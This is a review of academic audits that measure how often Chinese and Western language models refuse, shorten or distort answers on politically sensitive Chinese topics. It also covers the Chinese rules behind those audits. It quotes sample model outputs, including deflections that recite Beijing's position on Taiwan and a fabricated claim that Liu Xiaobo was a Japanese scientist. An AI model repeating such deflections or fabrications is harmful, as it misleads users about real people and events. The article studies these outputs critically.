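# Political Censorship Rates in Chinese and Western Language Models: What Academic Audits Measure and Find

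## What a censorship audit counts, and the rules Chinese developers work under

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to reply to questions. People increasingly use these models to look things up, including about politics. Some of the most capable models come from China, where the state restricts which political content may appear in public. Researchers have tried to measure how much these restrictions affect the models' replies. Their main method is the audit, a study in which they send a fixed set of questions to several models and score the replies by stated rules.

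A censorship audit usually produces a rate. For example, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused about 36 percent of the questions it was asked in Chinese, while OpenAI's GPT-4o refused none. A model counts as Chinese if its developer is based in China, wherever people use it. To judge such a figure, readers need to know how the researchers turned replies into a percentage and what Chinese law required of the developer.

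### From a question to a rate

One of the 145 questions on Pan and Xu's list is about Gao Yu, a Chinese journalist. The tester sends the question in the same words to every model in the study, normally through an API, which lets programs send questions to a model. The text each model returns is then scored.

Pan and Xu first check whether the model answered at all. ChatGLM, another Chinese model, sometimes apologised and explained that as an AI assistant it could only provide objective information. They count a reply like that as a refusal, along with the rare empty reply. They also check replies against a short answer key. A correct reply about Gao Yu must state that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. They label even a long, courteous reply "completely inaccurate" if it fails to convey the key facts.

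Models word their replies differently from run to run, so the tester repeats each question. If a model declines a question about Gao Yu 40 times out of 100, its refusal rate on that question is 40 percent. People quote the average of these rates across all the questions.

### Where the content goes missing

A refusal rate doesn't show which part of the system produced the refusals. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) write in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* that DeepSeek's restrictions could come from its training text, later training on policy, or filtering applied afterward.

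Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The model can't learn from material that censors have already removed from that text. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, call the result censorship bias, and they include the effect of writers' self-censorship. The gaps probably vary by topic. King, Pan and Roberts found in 2013 that censorship on Chinese social media allowed criticism of the government but removed posts tied to collective action, such as protests, and they followed up with randomised experiments in 2014. Pan and Xu infer that material on collective action is largely absent from the Chinese text that models train on. Developers outside China also use Chinese web text, so their models can have the same gaps.

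Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how a model replies, including what it declines to answer. Developers everywhere use it to teach models to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, and they can add political refusals in the same way. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1, a model that normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On many sensitive Chinese topics, it skipped the reasoning and gave a stock reply. It did the same when people ran it privately, without DeepSeek's service, so the restriction is in the model itself. Pretraining and post-training both shape the model, so running it privately can't strictly show which one produced the restriction. But a gap in knowledge alone would not explain the missing reasoning, which looks much more like a trained behaviour.

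R1's stock replies took two forms. It apologised and declined when asked to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, but when asked for the history behind Taiwan's independence movement, it recited Beijing's position that Taiwan has always belonged to China. The Taiwan reply is a deflection, which avoids the question without openly refusing. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English prompts that triggered one behaviour or the other, of which 97.3 percent drew the official-sounding statement and 2.7 percent drew an open refusal. They selected the prompts because R1 censored them, so these shares don't measure how often R1 censors. However, an audit counting only open refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship in this set.

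The remaining place where censorship can occur is the service filter, separate software that the provider runs to block or delete questions or replies. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic between five Chinese chat apps and their servers in March 2025 while putting 80 sensitive questions to each app in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Some questions never reached the model, and others were stopped after the app had run a web search. In other cases, the model's answer began to appear on the screen before the app deleted it. When they asked Alibaba's Qwen who the leader of China is, the traffic contained a plain reply naming Xi Jinping, but the user got a content security warning.

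In Simplified Chinese, Baidu's app blocked 61 of the 80 questions at least once, while ByteDance's Doubao blocked 5. Blocks on the question itself were highly consistent across runs, but of 349 queries whose answer was removed during or after writing, only 29 had it removed in all five runs. Ablove and colleagues argue that companies need these filters because post-training is too erratic to meet a legal duty. When a model itself refused a question, it did so in only about three of five runs.

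### What a tester can observe

A tester who uses the consumer app sees the combined effect of training and filtering, as an ordinary user does, and often can't tell them apart. Doubao's filter, for example, delivers its refusals as though they were normal replies, and Ablove and colleagues had to read the decrypted traffic to identify it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run the model outside the developer's service. The provider can't filter the answers there, so any omissions come from training.

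Most audits use the API, which makes their results harder to interpret because replies reflect both the model's training and any filter the provider applies to that route. For Google's Gemini, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, collected one set of replies with nearly all the safety filters off and another with the default settings, because people using the app can't turn the filters off. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, warns in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) that one prompt can produce different output through a chat interface, the developer's own API and resellers such as OpenRouter, some of which may run other variants of the model or add their own instructions. API testing also misses some sanctions. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found censorship of whole conversations and of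 accounts, which their scores for single replies leave out.

Noels and colleagues suggest using the form of a refusal to infer which stage produced it. An error message, or one canned sentence in answer to many different questions, suggests a filter, while a refusal in fresh wording suggests post-training. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the canned sentence is the weaker evidence because a model can
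 also generate one. Ablove and colleagues logged 36 DeepSeek replies with identical wording, starting "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question", and found from the traffic that the model had generated them. Naseh and colleagues give the same sentence as an example of R1's refusals.

### The 2023 Measures and their enforcement

The main legal text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), cited here from AGORA's English copy. Seven government bodies issued the Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including those provided through an API, but not to research and development that never reaches that public.

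Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion or the overturn of the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The ban also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. The article names no events or people, so a company can't look up whether a question about Gao Yu is acceptable, which gives it a reason to err towards refusing. If a model produces illegal content, Article 14 requires the provider to stop generating it, remove it, report the matter to the authorities and correct the model through further training, so the law affects post-training as well as filtering.

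Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state. Pan and Xu say providers must complete both steps before release, and CEIAS also describes registration as a condition of public launch. The article itself doesn't specify timing, but the April 2023 draft required providers to apply for the assessment before offering a service to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

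Under Article 21, penalties mostly come from the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. If those laws do not specify a penalty, regulators can issue warnings, public criticism and orders to correct the violation. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious. Violations can also lead to criminal liability.

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It regulates AI roughly as it has long regulated social media: it makes companies police content and can fine them or shut them down if they don't. Ablove and colleagues cite reports that two sites had to shut down in July 2023, before the Measures took effect, for offering generative AI without meeting legal requirements. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment account of CAC teams auditing models with a strong focus on whether they respond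 "appropriately" to politically sensitive queries. Pan and Xu also describe a CAC campaign that ran from April to July 2025. The CAC's report on the campaign praised the developer Baichuan for dropping questionable data sources and two other firms for blocking political and pornographic content more accurately.

Filings and registrations have grown quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, lists a total of 1,245 filed services by 31 October 2026. Another 955 apps or functions, which call a model already filed, had registered with local offices. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). A typical audit tests about nine models, a small sample of this market.

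### A test with two banks of questions

China also has a technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, that turns the bans into numerical requirements. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, and DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud business helped draft it. Its main text requires that at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output be free of 31 listed risks, the first group of which closely follows Article 4. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to elicit illegal content, and it must answer all others.

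An appendix sets out how to check the refusals, using two banks of at least 500 questions each:

| | Questions the model should refuse | Questions the model should not refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subjects | 17 kinds of risk, among them subversion, separatism and discrimination | China's system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among others |
| Smallest sample for a test | 300 questions | 300 questions |
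| Refusal rate needed to pass | at least 95 percent | at most 5 percent |

The right-hand column is surprising because it shows that a developer can't pass by having its model refuse every question about China. The model has to say something about the country's political system and history, and those answers must also meet the 90 percent threshold. This rewards approved answers over refusals. R1's recital about Taiwan is the kind of reply such a rule would encourage, although R1 was released before this standard took effect.

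The standard also bars providers from collecting training data from a source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and its appendix calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

Sources differ on how binding the standard is. A sales catalogue's entry for it, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), lists it as recommended, and the appendix with the two question banks is labelled "for reference". But the standard's introduction says that it supports filing and registration, and CEIAS says that providers must meet its tests to win approval. CEIAS adds that companies most likely write the harmless questions themselves, in which case a model could pass and still refuse many harmless questions. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* says it is unclear how far companies rushing to release new models will follow such guidelines.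 The thresholds are therefore good evidence of what regulators want, but weaker evidence of what any particular model does.

### Two meanings of censorship

Pan and Xu reserve the word censorship for restrictions that government regulation compels companies to carry out. Noels and colleagues also begin by defining censorship as deliberate restriction, but they drop the requirement of intent in a footnote because a tester can rarely establish it. They call a refusal "hard censorship" and the omission of a well-known fact from an otherwise on-topic answer "soft censorship", whatever the cause.

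Under the wide definition, a researcher can use simple counts to compute a censorship rate for any model from any country, but gaps in the training text, overcautious safety rules and government orders all add to that rate equally. Under the narrow definition, a refusal rate by itself is not a censorship rate. A refusal to discuss Gao Yu qualifies only if the developer built it in because of the law, and the reply alone cannot show that. Pan and Xu therefore compare Chinese models with models from outside China, and sensitive questions with 30 less-sensitive ones on subjects that people can discuss publicly in China. Even so, they say that their study does not establish that regulation caused the difference.

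The two camps also disagree about whether false answers count as censorship. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model answered that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, was a Japanese scientist. They treat such a reply as a sign of censorship, because it withholds the truth and makes it harder to find. Noels and colleagues would classify it as a hallucination instead, because they consider a provider unlikely to steer its model into making things up. Pan and Xu's rule can make a model that lacks the information look censored, while the other rule would miss a model that had learned to avoid questions by making up answers.

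Naseh and colleagues avoid the question of intent in another way, by applying the term "local censorship" only where R1 withholds an answer that models from other developers give. Without this comparison, a count of refusals would have made an American model look like a heavy censor of Chinese politics. When they tested OpenAI's o3-mini-high on an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, it declined about 83 percent, largely because many of the prompts asked for something harmful in its own right.

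## Measuring refusal, length and accuracy: Pan and Xu's audit of nine models

Many of the prompts that o3-mini-high declined asked for something harmful. Pan and Xu largely avoided that problem by asking only for information. Each of their 145 questions begins "Please tell me about" (请介绍) and then names a subject, such as a person, a protest or a law. The question closest to a risky request asks, in its Chinese version, how people can get past internet censorship.

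### The questions

Pan and Xu wrote the list in Chinese in June 2023, translated it into English, and marked the source of each question. They attribute 74 questions to Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. Roberts (2021), in *Censorship's Effect on Incidental Exposure to Information*, dates the full block to 19 May 2015. Another 57 questions come from Human Rights Watch's China reports for 2015 to 2022. The remaining 14 cover subjects that King, Pan and Roberts had found censors removing from social media.

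Pan and Xu deliberately built the list from subjects that the Chinese state suppresses. DeepSeek's refusal rate of about 36 percent applies to those subjects, and nobody can infer from it how often DeepSeek refuses ordinary questions about China. The list is also dated. Most of the social-media events are from 2011, and no question covers the protests against Covid lockdowns in November 2022. Pan and Xu recommend that anyone reusing the list update it first.

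The 30 less-sensitive questions cover subjects open to public discussion in China and some on which the state publicises an official account. Pan and Xu chose them by their own judgement, leaving out dissidents and repressive events, and then checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information on them. The subjects include Mao Zedong, the Charity Law, George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and Xi Jinping. Replies on these subjects can still be censored. Alibaba's service filter, for example, withheld a plain reply that named Xi as China's leader.

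The wording may affect the results too. One question calls Ai Weiwei a "pro-democracy activist", and Pan and Xu accept that calling him an artist might have changed the replies. Other questions assume claims that Beijing disputes, such as "mass detentions in Xinjiang". Every model got the same wording, so the comparison between models is fair, but different wording could raise or lower all the Chinese models' rates together. The English version is also blunter than the Chinese in places. It has "the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" where the Chinese has only "the June Fourth incident", and "the 50 Cent Party", a mocking name for paid pro-government commenters, where the Chinese has "internet commentators". These differences could affect comparisons of a model's refusal rates in the two languages.

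### Nine models, 100 conversations each

Pan and Xu chose nine widely used models. Four are Chinese: BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek. The other five are American: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 2, and Llama2-uncensored, a variant that outside developers retrained to refuse less. The article's list of models dates DeepSeek and GPT-4o to 2025 and the rest to 2023. It gives no version number for DeepSeek, which makes the DeepSeek results harder to reproduce.

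The models Pan and Xu tested date from 2023 to early 2025 and are now several generations old. More recently, the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and found balanced answers in only 17 to 41 percent of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Aleph Alpha scored balance rather than refusal, so its figures can't be used to update Pan and Xu's.

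For each model, Pan and Xu ran 100 separate conversations and asked all 145 questions once in each, in a fresh random order. That makes 14,500 replies per model at each setting, except for Ernie Bot, from which they couldn't get the full 100 conversations. If earlier exchanges stay in the model's input, one refusal may make the next more likely, so a question about the Charity Law might be refused because it came straight after one about Falun Gong. The random order spreads any such effect evenly over the questions, so it shouldn't make one topic look more censored than another. The effect could still shift the average refusal rate, and a user asking a single question in a new chat might see a different rate.

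Pan and Xu also ran several models at more than one temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's wording varies between runs. Temperature hardly affected refusal rates. DeepSeek refused 36.5 percent of the time at both of its settings, and Ernie Bot's rate varied by no more than half a percentage point across three.

Pan and Xu ran all of these tests through APIs, so the scores leave out the censorship of whole conversations that they saw when testing by hand. On Ernie Bot, for example, certain questions triggered a message suggesting a change of topic, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the chat history. In the tests for *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, DeepSeek's API sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, which suggests that the API is filtered too.

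### How Pan and Xu scored the replies

Human annotators first picked out the phrases that models commonly used when they didn't answer. Pan and Xu then chose six Chinese keywords to identify refusals: two words for "sorry", and the phrases "I am unable", "I cannot", "I do not have" and "I do not know". They also set a limit of 100 characters, so that a long answer containing an apology wouldn't count. They preferred this rule to machine labelling because it is simple and transparent, and it agreed with human and model judgements more than 90 percent of the time.

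The rule can overcount or undercount refusals. If a model has no information about a 2013 protest in the village of Pantu and says so, the rule counts its reply as a refusal. Noels and colleagues had the same problem when their scoring model marked some admissions of ignorance as refusals. They say such replies may be harmless, but add that the model could have made something up instead, so unusual caution about certain politicians might itself be a form of censorship.

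A long deflection, however, does not count as a refusal under the rule. When Pan and Xu asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China showed him to be a democracy activist, and that everyone should obey the law and safeguard social stability. The Chinese text is about 108 characters long and contains none of the six keywords, so it counts as an answer. DeepSeek's "Content Exists Risk" error also contains none of the keywords, and would count as a refusal only if the researchers' software recorded it as an empty reply.

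Agreement of just over 90 percent means the rule may misjudge nearly one reply in ten. Even if all those errors went in the same direction, DeepSeek's 36 percent would stay far above GPT-4o's zero. But the errors could reverse the order of DeepSeek and Ernie Bot, which are less than five points apart.

Length is the number of characters in the reply shown to the user, excluding any reasoning the model writes first. This measure is easy to reproduce, but it partly reflects each model's usual writing style. GPT-4o writes nearly twice as much as GPT-3.5, although neither refuses these questions. A long reply can also consist of official slogans.

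To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each reply with a benchmark answer in Chinese. For example, a reply about *Nineteen Eighty-Four* counts as completely inaccurate unless it identifies the book as a novel and names its author. This standard is low, since a reply stating that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested would meet it even if it went on to call the arrest deserved. Pan and Xu excluded the two Llama models from this measure because they sometimes answered Chinese questions in English, and translating those answers into Chinese could introduce errors.

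The accuracy scores agreed with human judgements 83 percent of the time, which is weaker than it sounds because most replies are not completely inaccurate. If the replies that humans checked resembled the rest, a scorer who marked every reply as not completely inaccurate would have agreed with the humans close to 90 percent of the time. The article doesn't say how the researchers chose the replies for checking or whether the scoring errors tended to be too harsh or too lenient, so small differences in accuracy between models deserve little trust.

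### Results for questions in Chinese

The figures below are derived from the regression table in Pan and Xu's supporting information. Ranges show the lowest and highest results for models tested at several temperatures.

| Model | Date | Refused (%) | Average length (characters) | Completely inaccurate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60.2 | 172 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36.5 | 265–279 | 21.5–22.6 |
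| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 31.7–32.0 | 180–184 | 17.7 |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 9.9 | 422 | 8.6 |
| Llama2-uncensored | 2023 | 2.8 | 319 | not scored |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.6–2.4 | 377–387 | 10.0–10.7 |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 1.3 | 315 | not scored |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 0–0.1 | 965–998 | 7.8–8.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 0 | 513–518 | 6.2–7.1 |

The refusal result is solid. Even ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, refused more than three times as often as any American model, and no plausible fault in the keyword rule would explain the gap for the other three. The lowest rates are harder to interpret. Llama2-uncensored refused more often than any other American model, including the ordinary Llama 2, although it was designed to refuse less. The keyword rule probably picks up a percent or two of replies that have nothing to do with censorship.

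BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Ethnic issues came next, followed by protests and civic groups, religion, sovereignty (mainly Taiwan and Hong Kong) and freedom of expression. It seldom refused questions about historical events or about Chinese leaders and policies. The other three Chinese models followed nearly the same order.

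The rate for leaders and policies is low partly because 12 of the 17 questions in that group are on the less-sensitive list. It is more surprising that the models mostly answered the history questions, since five of those seven, including the ones on the Cultural Revolution and the Great Leap Forward, are not on that list.

The overall refusal rate also depends on the mix of topics. Sovereignty accounts for 36 of the 145 questions and democratic movements for only 12. BaiChuan's rate would have been even higher if those numbers were reversed. Models can also refuse questions that aren't on the list. DeepSeek once refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and they suggest this may have been because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao.

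### Are the answers shorter?

Refusals are short, so a model that refuses often will have a low average length. Pan and Xu therefore measured length again without the refusals, and they report that Chinese models still write less on average. Most of the remaining difference comes from GPT-4o. With each model counted once, the four Chinese models average about 359 characters and the five American ones about 506. Without GPT-4o, the American average falls to 387, and the gap shrinks from 147 characters to 28. ChatGLM averaged 447 characters, more than GPT-4's 382 to 390, and DeepSeek also wrote more than GPT-4 at one of its two settings.

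It makes more sense to compare each model with itself, using the answer lengths that Pan and Xu also published for the 30 less-sensitive questions as a baseline.

| Model | All 145 questions (characters) | 30 less-sensitive questions (characters) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 386–425 | 579–602 | −31% |
| Ernie Bot | 244–251 | 321–325 | −23% |
| BaiChuan | 337 | 422 | −20% |
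| GPT-4o | 965–998 | 1,102–1,125 | −12% |
| GPT-4 | 382–390 | 413–416 | −7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 513–518 | 541–550 | −5% |
| ChatGLM | 447 | 457 | −2% |
| Llama 2 | 318 | 322 | −1% |
| Llama2-uncensored | 328 | 331 | −1% |

Every model gives shorter answers on the full list than on the 30 easier questions, presumably because there is more to say about Mao than about a village protest. The American models' answers are 1 to 12 percent shorter. Those from DeepSeek, Ernie Bot and BaiChuan are at least 20 percent shorter, and even that understates the drop, because the full list includes the 30 easier questions. So these three models do seem to leave things out on sensitive subjects even when they answer, while ChatGLM shows no sign of this.

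### Are the answers less accurate?

Pan and Xu sort the completely inaccurate replies into three kinds. The first is refutation, in which the model disputes the question, as in the reply about Wei Jingsheng. That reply objected to the label "democracy activist", which the question had supplied, so a neutral wording might not have provoked it. The second is avoidance. Asked about internet censorship, one model left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites, and wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". The third is fabrication, as in the reply that described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology, among other things, even though the question had introduced him as a Nobel Peace Prize winner.

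The supporting information describes all the Chinese models as significantly less accurate than GPT-3.5, but its regression table supports this only for Ernie Bot and DeepSeek. BaiChuan and ChatGLM are 2.2 and 2.5 points worse than GPT-3.5, with a standard error of 3.4 points, so neither difference is statistically significant. Both also have lower inaccuracy rates than GPT-4. DeepSeek is significantly less accurate than both GPT models, and its inaccuracy rate is at least 10 points higher than GPT-4's, a gap of more than three standard errors. The choice of model generally matters much less for accuracy than for refusal. Model and temperature together account for about 30 percent of the variation in refusal rates across questions, and for under 4 percent of the variation in inaccuracy.

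BaiChuan's good score may be an illusion, because a model that refuses 60 percent of the time has fewer chances to be wrong. It depends on what the percentage is a percentage of. Suppose 8.3 percent is the share of all BaiChuan's replies, refusals included. BaiChuan answered only 39.8 percent of the time, so the share of its actual answers that were completely inaccurate is 8.3 divided by 39.8, or about 21 percent. The same sum changes the other models' scores by differing amounts:

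| Model | Inaccurate, as published (%) | Inaccurate, as a share of answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek (temperature 0) | 22.6 | 36 |
| Ernie Bot | 17.7 | 26 |
| BaiChuan | 8.3 | 21 |
| GPT-4 (temperature 0) | 10.0 | 10 |
| ChatGLM | 8.6 | 10 |

On this reading, BaiChuan's answers are about twice as likely as GPT-4's to be completely inaccurate, even though it refused many of the hardest questions. ChatGLM's rate still matches GPT-4's. Refusals and inaccurate answers could also be added together, which would mean that BaiChuan failed to give the basic facts about 69 percent of the time, DeepSeek 59 percent, Ernie Bot 50 percent and ChatGLM 19 percent, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4.

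If the published percentages already leave out refusals, none of this applies, and BaiChuan's answers are about as accurate as the American models'. But the percentages are more likely shares of all replies. The regression for inaccuracy has 1,885 observations, which is exactly 13 model settings times 145 questions, so no question dropped out for any setting. If Pan and Xu had scored only the answers, any question that a model refused in every conversation would have had no inaccuracy rate and would have dropped out. BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, so it probably refused at least one question in all 100 conversations. This isn't proof, and neither the article nor its supporting information settles the matter, but someone should be able to check with the reply-level data that Pan and Xu deposited in the Harvard Dataverse.

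Pan and Xu say in a note that completely inaccurate answers can come from filtering, or from a model inventing things where its training data are thin. Asking the same question repeatedly can help separate these causes. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* describes newer open-weight models from Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax that often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods about subjects such as Falun Gong, but sometimes answer correctly, so they must have the knowledge. Pan and Xu's 100 conversations per model would allow the same check. If the model that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist described him correctly in some other conversations, ignorance alone can't explain the false answer.

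## Testing explanations: prompt language, training data and legal duties

Pan and Xu suspect that the law is the main reason Chinese models refuse so often. But censored training text could also cause refusals, and so could differences between developers, since Chinese companies may have fewer resources or customers with different tastes. Pan and Xu made three comparisons to test whether these other causes could explain the refusals without the law.

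### The same questions in English

Pan and Xu also put the 145 questions in English to every model except Ernie Bot. They reasoned that if training on censored Chinese text caused the refusals, models should refuse more often in Chinese. They report that all the models did, though the difference must be tiny for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which refused almost nothing in Chinese. For each model, the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The article charts the English rates without printing the numbers, so DeepSeek's 36 percent refusal rate in Chinese can't be compared with an exact English figure.

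Pan and Xu conclude that training data can't explain the whole gap. Their test is weaker than it looks, because what a model learns from Chinese text can also affect its English answers. A model trained mostly on censored text could have the same omissions in both languages.

A large gap in refusals between languages wouldn't have been clear evidence for the training-data explanation either, because the legal explanation also predicts more refusals in Chinese. The 2023 Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, where most people write in Chinese, so a company that wants to do no more than the law requires has good reason to restrict its Chinese replies most.

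Some newer models show a much larger difference between languages. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer when asked the same questions in Chinese. One of them, GLM-Z1, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive English prompts, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused in Chinese on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. It clearly has the information, so missing training text can't explain those refusals. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, likewise found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Pan and Xu found their small language difference in three Chinese models, and it may not hold for others.

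### Less-sensitive questions, and a model older than the rules

The second comparison uses the 30 less-sensitive questions. If Chinese models refused because they were technically weaker, or because Chinese customers wanted a more cautious product, they should also refuse these questions, such as those about the Charity Law. Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap between Chinese and other models on these questions, which is good evidence against both explanations.

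It is less useful for separating the effect of the law from that of the training data. Pan and Xu used Baidu to check that Chinese web text covers the 30 subjects, but censors have removed much of the text on the other subjects. A model trained on the remaining text might do better on the 30 questions even if nobody had taught it to refuse anything.

The third comparison is about timing. Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM released before the Measures took effect in August 2023. It refused about 10 percent of the time, against 32 to 60 percent for the later Chinese models, while the American models changed little over the same period. This fits the legal explanation, but the evidence comes from one model, and Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate. August 2023 isn't a clean dividing line either, because a draft of the Measures appeared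 in April and site closures were reported in July. ChatGLM also refused more often than any American model, so something other than the final Measures was already affecting its refusals.

Pan and Xu accept that training data and engineering choices may have contributed to the difference, but argue that these can't explain all of it. They don't claim to have proved that regulation is the cause.

### Western models in two Chinese scripts

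American companies have no duty to make the models they sell outside China follow its content rules. If those models give answers closer to Beijing's line when prompted in Chinese, training data is the likely explanation. Ahmed and colleagues tested seven American models between November 2024 and January 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, and Meta's Llama 3.2.

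Researchers wrote each prompt in both Simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, and Traditional characters, the standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The words and grammar stayed the same, which removed the translation problems that affect comparisons with English. The web text in each script differs, however, because far more of the Simplified text has passed through censorship.

The researchers prompted the models to "tell me about" 582 terms from Chinese blocklists, 500 political prisoners and 65 hand-picked sensitive subjects. They used 491 ordinary nouns as a control, because censors have no reason to censor them. They sent each prompt ten times. In one example, ChatGPT's answer about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese described their festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. Its answer in Traditional Chinese described mass detention and accused the Chinese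 government of genocide.

The refusal counts fit the theory badly. The models refused 9,835 times in Traditional characters and 7,850 times in Simplified, although any effect of censorship should have raised the Simplified count. Gemini 1.5 Flash produced most of the difference, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more often in Simplified. Ahmed and colleagues treat a significant difference in either direction as potential evidence of censorship bias, which makes their hypothesis easier to support. The largest category of refusals was sexual terms, which have little to do with politics.

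The researchers also sent the prompts in English and asked for the answer in Chinese. This cut total refusals by about half, from 17,685 to 8,741. So these Western models also refused more when the prompt was in Chinese, although no Chinese law required them to.

The content of the answers gives better support for censorship bias. Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Baidu's censored encyclopedia from Chinese Wikipedia. When tested on news articles, it distinguished Chinese state media from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* with 91 percent accuracy. With Chinese prompts, four of the seven models produced significantly more censored-looking text in Simplified characters, though the two Claude models showed the opposite pattern. In a separate analysis of tone, four models gave significantly more neutral answers in Simplified.

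Some of these differences also appeared for the ordinary nouns, where censorship can't be the reason. Even without those cases, five of the seven models still show an effect on tone or on resemblance to censored text, while Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet show none. Ahmed and colleagues can't prove that censored text caused the remaining differences, because the developers don't publish their training data. But they searched Common Crawl, a huge web archive widely used for training, and found pages from 325 of the 326 sites they looked for, all known to follow Chinese information controls.

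### State media in the training data

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues changed a model's training data and measured the effect. They first searched CulturaX, an open training dataset, for state-coordinated text and identified more than three million Chinese-language documents, according to Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (2026). State-scripted news was 41 times as common in the data as entries from Chinese-language Wikipedia, according to Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026). Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic could reproduce distinctive state-media phrases at rates between 3 and nearly 10 percent, which suggests that their training data included this material.

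The team further trained Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained almost no Chinese state media, on 6,400 state-scripted news items. Osmonbekov reports that nearly 80 percent of its answers were then more favourable to Beijing than the original model's. After 64,000 items, it described China as democratic, whereas the original had called the country an autocracy. Princeton SPIA adds that other Chinese text had a weaker effect. Without that comparison, the change might have been due simply to training on more Chinese text.

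This experiment is the best evidence that state media can shift a model's answers. The size of the shift doesn't carry over to commercial models, though, because the team concentrated the state media at the end of Llama's training, while ordinary pretraining mixes it with far more text from other sources.

The team couldn't retrain commercial models, so they compared answers to the same political questions in two languages. The answer in Chinese was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. If language made no difference, these figures would be around 50 percent.

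The pattern extends beyond China. The team also studied 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that models described governments with tighter media control more favourably in the local language than in English. The researchers suspect this is a by-product of training rather than deliberate manipulation.

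The *Nature* audits date from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, a co-author of the paper, has since repeated the core studies on current models and found that all of them still give more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages. This shows another weakness of comparing languages, since a model equally slanted in both would show no difference.

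None of this work explains refusals very well. Training on state newspapers can affect what a model says about the Communist Party, but the newspapers contain no examples of an AI assistant refusing to answer. Censored training data could explain refusals by a model that lacks the information. Later training or a service filter is a much better explanation for a model like GLM-Z1, which answers in English and refuses in Chinese.

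### The same request, set in China and abroad

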